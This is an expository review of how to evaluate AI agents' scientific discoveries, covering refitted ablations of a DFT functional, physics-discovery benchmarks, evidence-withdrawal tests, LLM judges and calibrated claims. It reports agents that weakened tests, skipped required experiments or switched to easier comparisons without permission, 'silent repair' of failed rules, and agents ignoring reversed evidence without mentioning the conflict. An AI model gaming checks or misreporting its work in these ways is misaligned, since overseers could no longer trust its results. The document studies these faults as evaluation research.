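Switching off a term in a fitted model can make it look essential even when it is unnecessary, because the rest of the model was adjusted with that term in place. A fairer control removes the term and then refits everything else.

*Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange–Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) gives a detailed example from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum method that uses an approximate formula, called a functional, for part of the electrons' energy. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proposed new functionals. A program fitted each one to 870 reactions and scored it on 2,963 others, and these scores guided the choice between formulas. Another 1,152 reactions were held out for testing.

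The main result, O159, has 13 fitted parameters. Its new term changes the correlation energy of electrons with the same spin, which reflects how their motions are linked. It multiplies an existing factor in that energy by

1 + (β₀ + β₂w²) × r/(1 + r⁴).

Here r measures the spacing between electrons of that spin, w depends on their kinetic energy, and the fitted values of β₀ and β₂ are about −0.25 and −0.27. The multiplier is close to 1 where electrons are very crowded or very sparse. At intermediate densities it reduces the factor, by a maximum of 15% to 30% depending on w, so the researchers call it a density window.

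The agents themselves submitted many variants as controls during the search. The table gives errors on the 2,963 reactions used to choose between formulas.

| Version | Error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| O159, with the window | 3.332 |
| Window removed, everything else unchanged | 5.595 |
| Window removed, everything else refitted | 3.481 |
| Window moved to electrons of opposite spin, refitted | 3.682 |
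| Same window applied to both kinds of pair, refitted | 3.569 |
| Broader window, refitted | 3.420 |
| r³ in place of r⁴, refitted | 3.333 |

Removing the window raises the error by 68% without refitting, but by only 4.5% after refitting, because the other parameters can largely compensate for its absence.

Even that smaller difference has to be compared with the noise in the fitting. When Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani fitted the same formula from different starting values, the error varied by up to 0.09 kcal/mol. The window lowered the error by more than that, 0.149, but by only 0.056 in another fit that started from the best solution without a window. The controls give clearer evidence of where the window belongs. Moving it to electrons of opposite spin made the error larger than having no window, although the fit to the training reactions improved. The window's exact shape matters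 much less, since replacing r⁴ with r³ made almost no difference.

Refitting also showed that a smaller error for the hydrogen atom can't explain why O159 is more accurate overall than the version without a window. A hydrogen atom has one electron, so its correlation energy should be zero, but approximate functionals often give it some. O159 gives 3.52 kcal/mol, while the refitted version without a window gives 2.50, which is closer to zero. Removing the window without refitting raises the value to 4.55, and that result alone would have suggested that the window works by correcting this error.

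On the 1,152 held-out reactions, O159 had an error of 3.818 kcal/mol and the refitted version without the window had 3.865. This difference is well within the variation between fits. The established functional ωB97M-V had an error of 4.309, so about 90% of O159's improvement over it did not require the window. GAS22, an earlier functional found by an evolutionary search without language models, had a lower error than all three, at 3.599.

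The researchers then tested the window on 36 datasets from another collection, 20 of which had no counterpart in the original data. For 23 of the 36, they recorded predictions of whether the window would help, hurt or make no difference. They did this after seeing O159's results but before calculating the results without the window. They were right about 14, but they would have been right about 17 if they had predicted that the window would help every time. The window improved results on 14 of the 20 new datasets, but the average improvement was too small to distinguish from zero and came entirely from one dataset, the total energies of heavy atoms.

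The error for those atoms fell by 29%, an improvement the researchers had predicted from a similar trend in lighter atoms. But the trend in the lighter atoms did not always come from the window itself. For argon, the refitted version without the window gives an energy 13.0 kcal/mol too high. The window directly raises the energy by another 10.8 kcal/mol, yet O159's error is only 8.2 kcal/mol because changes in its other parameters more than offset this increase.

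## Measuring how often an agent's mechanisms are right

Reviewers benefit from knowing how often agents' accurate predictions have come with the right mechanism. If most have, a new accurate prediction is good evidence for the mechanism proposed with it. If few have, the reviewer has to test the mechanism directly. Measuring this rate requires a benchmark, which is a set of problems with known answers and a fixed way of scoring them.

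### Building the test

Testers alter a known law or invent a new one so that the model can't recall the answer from training. They let the agent choose its own experiments, because with a ready-made dataset someone has already chosen what to vary and how far. They also score prediction and explanation separately, since an agent can succeed at one and fail at the other, as in Chauhan's Synthetic Universes.

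The test also needs a condition in which a tempting wrong rule breaks. In one of the two-dimensional worlds of DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark by Wiemann and colleagues, a particle feels a screened force, which fades unusually fast with distance. The ordinary force in two dimensions is proportional to 1/r. The screened force is the ordinary one multiplied by

(r/λ) K₁(r/λ),

where K₁ is a standard function (a modified Bessel function) and λ is 2 in this world. The screened force is 1.5% weaker than the ordinary one at a distance of 0.2, 40% weaker at 2 and 98% weaker at 10. An agent that experiments only close to the source will probably report the ordinary force. The scoring can expose that mistake only if the held-out cases include long distances. Otherwise the wrong law passes, as it did in the run by He and colleagues where both the experiments and the held-out paths covered only mild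 conditions.

### Known laws with a change

In NewtonBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in October 2025, agents have to find altered versions of familiar physical laws. It has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026). Each task changes a law while keeping its units consistent, and the harder tasks make the equation more complicated or place it inside a larger system. In one example from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the agent sets two masses and the distance between them, measures the force, and has to find the altered law of gravitation.

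According to Wiemann and colleagues, frontier models reached roughly 30% accuracy on the complex tasks, and even minimal noise halved their performance. One likely reason is that small errors make similar laws hard to tell apart. Without noise, measuring a force at two distances determines the exponent of a power law exactly. If each reading has a random error of 5%, readings at distances 1 and 2 determine the exponent only to within about 0.1. An agent then can't distinguish 2.0 from 2.1, and may settle on the more familiar 2.0.

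NewtonBench tests a narrower skill than open research, because the agent already knows which variables matter. Its main score records whether the submitted formula has the same form as the hidden one. Kabra and colleagues, who also used NewtonBench, had a language model judge whether the forms matched and told it to ignore the values of constants.

Yu and colleagues reported the newest results in November 2026. Their software, EpiCompass, records an agent's hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the questions still open. It raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% over the best competing method, a relative gain that would take a model from 50% to about 60%. The tests used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B, none of which is among the strongest models now available.

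Yu and colleagues also classified the failures of a simpler agent running on the first of these models. The most common fault on NewtonBench was making a claim that the agent's own data didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

### Invented worlds

In DiscoverPhysics, an agent may have to find more than an altered formula. A world may contain invisible particles or a force that changes with time. Wiemann and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026 and kept 11 of its 22 worlds private so that future models could not train on them. The agent can run up to 16 rounds of experiments, in which the observed positions have about 5% noise, before it submits its program and explanation.

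The scorer first fits up to five adjustable numbers in the program to the agent's own data, so slightly wrong constants matter less than they did in Chauhan's gravity trials. To pass, the program's squared error on unseen particles must be below 10% of the variance in their positions, and a language model must give the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on the human-written rubric.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error |
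|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The other eight models passed fewer than 3% of worlds in one attempt. GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction error but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's lead was only about one world in a single attempt and three within five attempts. The comparison is also uneven because each model ran at its default reasoning effort, which was high for Claude and medium for GPT-5.5.

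The order reverses on prediction alone. GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in 64% of its attempts at the 11 public worlds, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a reviewer with one report. The five-attempt figure counts a world as passed if any of the five reports was right, but outside a benchmark nobody has an answer key to show which one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50% of worlds within five attempts. If every attempt at every world had an independent 26.4% chance of success, it would have passed 78% (1 − 0.736⁵). The actual rate was lower because it failed some worlds repeatedly.

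One of those worlds contains three hidden species of particle. All ten attempts by the two leading models failed there, each with a law that gave every particle the same strength. In another world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and neither model proposed their existence in any attempt. Agreement between repeated runs of an agent, or even between two different models, is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism.

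In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five attempts identified the force correctly but failed on prediction. One test particle passed straight through the centre, where the force becomes enormous, and the submitted programs handled this badly. One program sent the particle more than 250 units away.

### Whether choosing the experiments helped

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer chose the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent saw the results and proposed laws as usual, so any difference in its score should come from the choice of experiments. Both leading models did better with experiments they chose themselves. The open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, did about equally well either way.

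GPT-5.5 was ahead when agents had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round, though its prediction error kept falling. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving and had overtaken GPT-5.5 by 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then refine the numbers in it.

Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the same world show how much the choice can matter. The force in this world reverses direction at regular intervals. In one attempt, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured them over much longer periods and found the reversal. In the other, it guessed early on that the force was a steady 1/r attraction. It then measured over shorter and shorter periods, during which the force hardly changed, and submitted the wrong law after using five of its 16 rounds.

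Scores from later studies are hard to compare with these. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) used three of the public worlds with ten rounds and more noise, and also reported results with a lower explanation threshold of 0.75. EvoSCM, the agent that chose interventions by comparing causal models, improved on a baseline of 7% for GPT-5.5, although that model scored 22% in the original study. EpiCompass cut prediction error by up to 94% compared with the best competing method, but again on smaller models.

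### When no experiment could reveal the answer

An agent can also lose marks for failing to make a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) checks for this fault with a program that calculates how each possible observation would change if each unknown in the law changed slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every permitted observation the same, the permitted experiments can't determine that combination.

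They found two such worlds among the 11 public ones in DiscoverPhysics. In those two, the explanation failed in all 15 cases where the predictions were accurate. In the other worlds, it failed in 5 of 9 such cases.

One of the published examples shows how an agent can lose marks this way. In a world with "fractional" gravity, Qwen3.5-397B reported an inverse-square force and predicted the test particles almost perfectly. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional Laplacian, the mathematical operator that defines this world. But in two dimensions, one such operator (the square root of the ordinary Laplacian) gives a single source a force of exactly

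1/(2πr²).

The constant 1/(2π) is about 0.159, and the agent estimated 0.16. It appears to have found the right force but lost half the marks for not naming the operator behind it.

If no agent passed the two faulty worlds and the private worlds are sound, leaving out the faulty ones would raise Claude Opus 4.7's single-attempt rate from 26% to 29%. More important for a reviewer, only 4 of the 9 accurate predictions in the other public worlds came with the right explanation. In Synthetic Universes, 2 of 8 accurate predictions came with the right law. These samples are small, but neither benchmark supports assuming that an accurate prediction comes with the right mechanism.

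### Problems from working science

*EurekaBench*, released in October 2026, uses 26 problems that researchers are still working on. Ten come from neuroscience, seven from astrophysics, three each from plasma physics and computer science, two from geophysics and one from chemistry. For each problem, the agent has to explain a puzzling observation and write a program that predicts new data. It can experiment on a simulator or a similar computer model for up to four hours. It can also search the web, but it can't open the papers behind the problem.

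The benchmark has three scores. The first records whether the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field, and the second measures its predictions. The third is the share of 306 "insight" questions that someone could answer from the mechanism. For a problem about Antarctic ice, one question is whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when compressed and when stretched. The combined score pools the points for prediction and insight but is zero for any problem where the mechanism violates a basic assumption.

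| Solution | Prediction | Insight | Combined | Problems violating a basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 29.8% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 28.7% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 63.7% | 0 of 26 |

None of the seven agents exceeded the human solutions in predictive accuracy, although the paper's abstract says that agents surpass human scientists on this measure. The two best agents came within 1.4 percentage points of the human solutions. Predictive accuracy was also a poor indicator of insight. When two agents differed on both scores for the same problem, the one with better predictions had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

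The gap in insight probably overstates the difference in ability, because the comparison favours the human solutions. They are the current state of research on each problem, which took far longer than four hours to reach. The insight questions also came partly from that research, which gave the human mechanisms an advantage. An agent that discovered something else would get no credit for it.

In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 received the insight questions in advance for two problems, and the contribution of insight to its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. Part of the original gap therefore came from not knowing what the questions would be. A scientist facing a new phenomenon doesn't know that either, but the people who wrote the human solutions had in effect chosen some of the questions. The agents may also have had an advantage, if their training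 data included the source papers.

The scoring may also penalise caution. In a problem about how worms navigate, GPT-6 Astra reported that its observations folder was empty and that nothing defined the two signals it had to predict, and it wrote that it had established no mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 instead chose which nerve cells to use for the signals and gave a full explanation. A justified refusal earns no credit in the insight score, so an agent that fills the gaps with its own assumptions has more chances to score.

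For some problems, the ground truth is a trained model. The four problems about the human brain use TRIBE v2, which predicts brain scans from video, sound or text. GPT-6 Astra tested it with two recordings that were identical for the first 25 seconds and then differed. The predicted responses already differed in the first ten seconds, by about 41% of their usual size, so the model's output at one moment depends on sounds that come later. An agent studying how the brain anticipates words could therefore find a mechanism that describes TRIBE v2 correctly but doesn't exist in the brain.

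### Withdrawing the evidence

An agent can answer correctly without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by changing the data and keeping the questions the same. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different answer. A calculation fixed in advance confirmed that each change had worked.

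| Data supplied | Result for the Claude agents |
|---|---|
| Original | 95% correct |
| None | 83% correct |
| Evidence withdrawn | 77% of the credit kept |
| Evidence reversed | 61% followed the new evidence |

In one question, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose which of four genes had been used to identify the cells that line blood vessels in a human tendon. The researchers had deleted the correct answer, PECAM1, from the data. The model noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". This was sensible, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells. But the answer received full credit even though the supplied data could not have shown it.

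Zhang and Li therefore counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was withdrawn and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By this measure, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate on the original data, scored highest, at 56%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing.

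Ignoring reversed evidence isn't always a mistake, since a biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established knowledge. But most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, agents followed them only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

Prior knowledge seems to have been the main obstacle to following the evidence. In ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced every gene's name with a code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could analyse the data well enough, but when the genes were named they often relied on what they remembered instead.

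These 18 questions were chosen because a simple calculation could settle them, and the multiple-choice format made it easy to eliminate wrong answers. An agent in an invented world can rely less on what it already knows. For a claim about a familiar system, a reviewer can use the same approach by changing the law inside the simulation and running a fresh agent on it. If the agent reports the textbook mechanism for both the original and the changed simulation, its explanation probably didn't come from the simulation.

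### When a language model is the judge

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to grade explanations, because a program can't easily compare two pieces of prose. Zhang and Li measured how often such a judge scored a run that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it. A judge with the original answer key did so only about 12% of the time, and a second judge from another company did so 10% of the time. The two judges' scores were strongly correlated (0.91), but this agreement only reflected a shared fault. Telling the judges that matching the key was not enough raised the figures to 83% and 73%.

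The judges in *EurekaBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run further experiments to see what followed from an agent's mechanism, which makes it hard to separate the agent's insight from the judge's. When the judges had no simulator and gave credit only for insights that the agent itself had stated and tested, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

There is little evidence on how well such grades agree with people's. Experts who reviewed some of the *EurekaBench* submissions thought certain verdicts were too generous, but they did not grade the individual questions. A fusion researcher rated Claude Fable 5.1's work on one problem above the other submissions, but considered it closer to a master's student's than a researcher's. Wiemann and colleagues used one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and give no figure for its agreement with people. They argue that it did not simply favour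 Claude, because it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations whenever the agents had eight rounds or fewer. Zhang and Li list human validation of their judges as future work. In Ríos-García and colleagues' study, experts agreed with nearly all of a model's labels, but those labels described steps in an agent's reasoning, not whether its mechanism was right.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when few explanations are right. Suppose 25 of 100 explanations are right, and the judge classifies both right and wrong explanations correctly 90% of the time. It will pass about 22 of the right explanations and 8 of the wrong ones. The reported success rate is then 30% instead of 25%, and about a quarter of the explanations that pass are wrong.

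A tester can reduce this problem by asking for the mechanism as a formula as well as in words, and having a program compare the formula with the hidden law at settings where rival mechanisms predict different results. People should regrade a random sample of both the passes and the failures among explanations that still need a judge. The tester should also give the judge some explanations known to be wrong, including fluent ones with accurate predictions, and count how many it passes.

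## Deciding what a passed or failed check allows one to claim

The word "validated" could describe a rule that matches six old simulations or a mechanism that predicted a new experiment. A reviewer should say which checks a claim has passed and choose wording no stronger than those checks support. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) suggests stating each claim next to a stronger one that the evidence doesn't support. The table does this for six grades of support.

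| Result of the check | Wording it allows | Wording it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the suggesting cases | "The rule is consistent with the cases used to form it" | "The rule predicts the outcome" |
| Predicts fresh cases in the same regime | "The rule predicts new cases under these conditions" | "The rule holds generally" |
| Survives a shifted regime | "The mechanism also predicted the result at these other settings" | "This mechanism is the cause" |
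| Survives removal of the claimed cause | "In this simulation, the effect depends on this cause" | "This is how it works in nature" |
| Holds in an independent code | "The result does not come from a fault in one program" | "The equations are right" |
| Holds in experiment | "The real system behaved as predicted under these conditions" | "The law is universal" |

A mechanism survives removal of its claimed cause if the effect disappears, or shrinks by the predicted amount, when someone switches that cause off.

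A claim can reach a later grade without reaching the earlier ones, so the report should list each grade separately. For example, two independent codes can agree on where carbon monoxide binds to platinum and both be wrong, because they share an approximation.

Li's scale has seven levels, from an AI system's hypothesis to a finding fit for use in a drug, material or machine. Support from a simulation reaches only the second level, even if it includes runs with one component removed. Li judges that much of the current evidence from AI science falls between the second and fourth levels, though public descriptions can place it in the top three.

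Experiments don't remove this problem. Many people repeated the claim that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had discovered 43 new materials. After a correction and further discussion, Li supports the narrower claim that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and characterise target compounds. Establishing whether the compounds were new requires identifying their crystal phases correctly, searching existing databases and having independent experts review the results.

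The same limits apply to titles and abstracts, which can imply more than any sentence in the report. If a claim is too strong for its evidence, the author can collect more evidence, narrow the range it covers, or change "shows" to "suggests".

### How much a pass adds

Passing a check rules out the mechanisms that would have failed it, but it can't prove that the remaining one is right. Eulig calls the regime-shift check one-sided because a wrong mechanism may predict correctly at every setting tried. For example, the pendulum formula T₀(1 + θ₀²/16) passes at release angles of 30 and 60 degrees with a tolerance of 1%, but fails at 90 degrees, where its prediction is 2.2% too low.

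A law can fit the data very well and still include a feature that the data don't show. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes a task on how readily gold captures neutrons of different energies. Qwen3.7-Max produced the best fit, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 equals the strongest published formula. But its law had a second peak near 47 electronvolts that is absent from the data, and the law scored zero for scientific validity.

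A pass should raise confidence in a mechanism more when wrong mechanisms rarely pass the same check. Suppose a reviewer gives a mechanism a 10% chance of being right. A right mechanism passes 95% of the time, failing occasionally because of noise, and a wrong one passes 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such mechanisms, 95 of the 100 right ones would pass, along with 450 of the 900 wrong ones. A mechanism that passes therefore has a 95/545, or about 17%, chance of being right.

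If a shifted regime lets only 10% of the wrong mechanisms through, 90 of them pass instead of 450, and the chance rises to 95/185, or 51%. In general,

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right mechanisms) / (pass rate of wrong ones).

| Check | Wrong mechanisms that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same regime | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Shifted regime | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |

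These rates are illustrative. A reviewer could base the starting chance on how often agents' mechanisms have been right in benchmarks, but the pass rates are harder to estimate. Eulig's 28 runs, for example, are too few for this.

The reviewer also can't multiply the odds again for every pass. A wrong mechanism that passes in the shifted regime would probably pass in the original one too, so the easier check would add almost nothing, and the chance that the mechanism is right would stay near 51%. If the results of the two checks were independent, passing both would raise that chance to 67%.

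A check that every mechanism passes provides no evidence for any of them, so a "supported" label from Takahara and Mizoguchi's crystal agent means little if the agent's preferred hypotheses faced checks that were too easy to pass.

### Diagnosing a failure

The failure rates in the table apply only if the check itself worked. Before rejecting a mechanism, the reviewer should consider four explanations for the failure.

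| Explanation | How to test it | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Too few events | Compare the miss with the random error | Repeat the check with more events, choosing the number beforehand |
| Small coefficient errors that accumulate | Refit only the coefficients, or compare forces at the same positions | The prediction still failed, but the form of the law may be right |
| Faulty simulation | Reproduce a known answer, refine the time step and try a second method | Discard the run, along with any passes from the same simulation |
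| Wrong mechanism | See whether the miss remains after the other three tests | Reject the mechanism, or revise it and start again with fresh cases |

Eulig's particle study shows how having too few events differs from using a measure that can't distinguish the particles. At 25 metres from the detector, the share of early photons differs between muons and electrons by less than one standard error, even with about 500 events per particle. If the difference is real, showing it at three standard errors would take more than nine times as many events. At 10 metres, the spread of arrival times fails because a muon's sharp burst and its few late photons happen to produce about the same spread as an electron's shower. More events would only confirm that the spreads are about the same.

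A reviewer has to fix the number of events in advance, because adding events until the mechanism passes gives it many chances to pass by coincidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that studies by agents often rely on a single random seed or make comparisons without estimating the variation, which makes noise look like a discovery. The same habits can make a sound mechanism appear to fail.

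Accumulating errors may explain the failed orbit predictions in Chauhan's benchmark. Other failures had nothing to do with physics, because a run crashed or the scoring program couldn't read the answer. Chauhan recorded these separately and allowed a crashed run to be repeated only if it had produced no completed answer. When unusual notation made valid answers unreadable, Chauhan repaired the scoring program and used it to rescore all the completed answers. A reviewer who finds a fault in a simulation should likewise rerun every case, including those that passed.

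An agent can help with the diagnosis. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, built SAGE, a system that proposes three to five explanations for a disappointing experiment, each with evidence from the run. A second model, told to be sceptical, scores how serious each problem is. A fixed rule then decides whether to accept the result, refine the method, redesign the experiment or abandon the hypothesis. The rule also prevents SAGE from abandoning a hypothesis just because a valid experiment gave a weak result.

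SAGE produced usable measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for a system that wrote a single critique after each failure. This shows that SAGE was better at getting experiments to work, but not how often its diagnoses were correct.

### No silent repair

Silent repair means changing a rule after it fails and reporting the new version as if it had passed the original check. Suppose an agent claims that a pendulum's period never changes, sees the claim fail at 30 degrees and adds the term θ₀²/16. The new formula matches the 30-degree result to within 0.03%, but that result is now one of the cases that suggested the formula. The formula needs a new test, such as a release at 60 degrees, and the report needs to mention the earlier failure.

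A patched rule may well be better than the original, but each patch counts as another rule tried.

Agents can also weaken the test instead of changing the rule. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines the records of 64 submissions by nine agents working on open scientific problems. Some agents treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement. Others ran fewer experiments than the task required or switched to an easier comparison without permission. The paper notes that such changes can be reasonable in research. But in a check they change what a pass means, so a reviewer should compare the tests in the log with those in the registered entry.

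### When checking outcomes is enough

A clockmaker whose pendulum always swings through the same few degrees can rely on the constant-period rule without knowing why it works. Eulig accepts this argument for applications where the conditions of use match the tested ones, such as a classifier that will only be used on data like its test data. Checking the mechanism would then be unnecessary.

Grosso and colleagues give an example from particle physics, where programs identify the sprays of particles that come from collisions. Once physicists have measured how often such a program is right under all the relevant conditions, they don't need to understand its individual decisions. If a program finds 60% of the interesting sprays instead of 80%, they must collect more data, but their conclusions remain valid as long as they account for the lower rate.

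Someone still has to check that conditions in the training simulation match those in the real data. For example, the program's success rate may depend on how many collisions overlap in the detector. If that number differs between the two, a fixed correction will be wrong.

Eulig replies that scientific claims usually extend beyond the tested conditions. Nobody can hold out test cases from a regime that no one has examined, and Grosso and colleagues point out that new discoveries are most likely to lie there. An agent with a wrong mechanism may confidently predict nothing unusual there and so miss a discovery, and no check on known outcomes would reveal the mistake.

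Which side is right therefore depends on what the reviewer wants to claim. Checking outcomes is enough to support a rule limited to the tested range, but a claim about the cause usually requires a test outside that range.

### What checking costs

The regime-shift check needs at most one new simulation, but a full expert review takes far longer. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes automatic checks for every result, human inspection of a random sample and of anything those checks flag, and a full review for high-stakes claims. Mo acknowledges that detailed records take money and storage, and that strict requirements could disadvantage small research groups.

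A model could screen the claims before an expert sees them, but it might reject the few that are right. In a study of mathematical proofs, Nie, Ye and colleagues (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, October 2026) therefore limited how many valid proofs a screening system could reject, and tried to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

Their system, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from judging them. It divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts, and a model looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part. For each suspected error, OSVerify then asks a model 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any suspected error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

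The researchers compared OSVerify with asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof was valid. They used older, weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model doing the checking. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Problems | Invalid and valid proofs | Voting on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
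|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 and 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 and 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

OSVerify cut the number of invalid proofs that experts would have to read by an average of 46%, or 57% with extra training. If only 10% of proofs were valid, experts would have to read about 6.8 proofs for every valid one after voting, but 3.8 after OSVerify, at the Putnam rates. The calculation is the same as for the mechanism with a 10% starting chance.

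More computing doesn't fully explain the improvement, because when both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, OSVerify rejected 86% of the invalid proofs and voting rejected 41%. But Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs they reported results on. In a separate test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones, so most of the benefit remained.

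With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

The study covers only mathematics. An invalid proof contains a faulty step that a careful reader could find, but a wrong physical mechanism may still be coherent. A similar system could look for explanations that contradict the agent's own data, but it couldn't replace a new simulation.

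Stricter checks don't necessarily lead to better discoveries either. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, a preregistered study published in November. A small language model proposed rules for scheduling factory jobs and for deciding how much of a vehicle's computing to hand over to roadside units. For each task, the researchers ran 100 sessions of 20 proposals and paired each session with 20 random rules.

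The researchers applied a weak, a standard and a strict verifier to the same proposals. The strict one added a stress test, which for the vehicles meant assuming the worst radio conditions. For each verifier, they took the passing rule with the best training score and evaluated it once on new data. They had predicted that the model's advantage over random rules would grow as the verifier became stricter.

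The prediction failed for both tasks. In scheduling, the change in the advantage wasn't statistically significant. For the vehicles, the advantage fell from 0.10 with the standard verifier to 0.06 with the strict one. In one vehicle session, the stress test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on new data, and the rule chosen in its place scored zero.

A stricter check helps only if it rejects wrong mechanisms more readily than right ones. Suppose a check passes 10% of wrong mechanisms and 20% of right ones. A pass would raise the chance that a mechanism is right from 10% to only 18%, about the same as with the easy check in the earlier example, and the check would reject four out of five right mechanisms.

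In scheduling, adding the random rules to the model's proposals improved the results more than stricter checking did. However, the researchers noticed this improvement only afterwards, and adding the rules didn't help with the vehicles. They have planned a separate test.

The study was also limited to two tasks and a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The weak and standard verifiers chose the same rule in 199 of 200 pairs, so the predicted steady improvement from weak to standard to strict was almost impossible to observe. To avoid this problem, a reviewer should check that some possible result would count as a pass before finalizing an entry. The study also measured how well rules performed, not whether anyone understood why they worked, so it isn't evidence against testing mechanisms in a shifted regime.

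### What to report

A short list of facts lets readers judge a claim. Mo recommends also recording the model's exact version, its prompts and settings, the date of use and any random seeds. The table uses the patched pendulum rule as an example, with invented dates.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules tried | Two: a constant period, then T₀(1 + θ₀²/16) |
| Suggesting cases | Releases at 5, 10, 15 and 30 degrees |
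| Fresh cases | Releases at 60 and 90 degrees |
| Prediction and date fixed | Ten swings take 20.06 × (1 + θ₀²/16) seconds, to within 1%; fixed on 3 March, before the runs on 4 March |
| Simulator and error | Leapfrog method with a step of 0.0125 seconds; error of about 0.001 seconds in ten swings at 15 degrees; no air resistance or stretching of the cord |
| Failures | The constant-period rule failed at 30 degrees, and the new formula was 2.2% too low at 90 degrees |
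| Tested range | 5 to 90 degrees; the new formula was within 1% at every tested angle up to 60 degrees |
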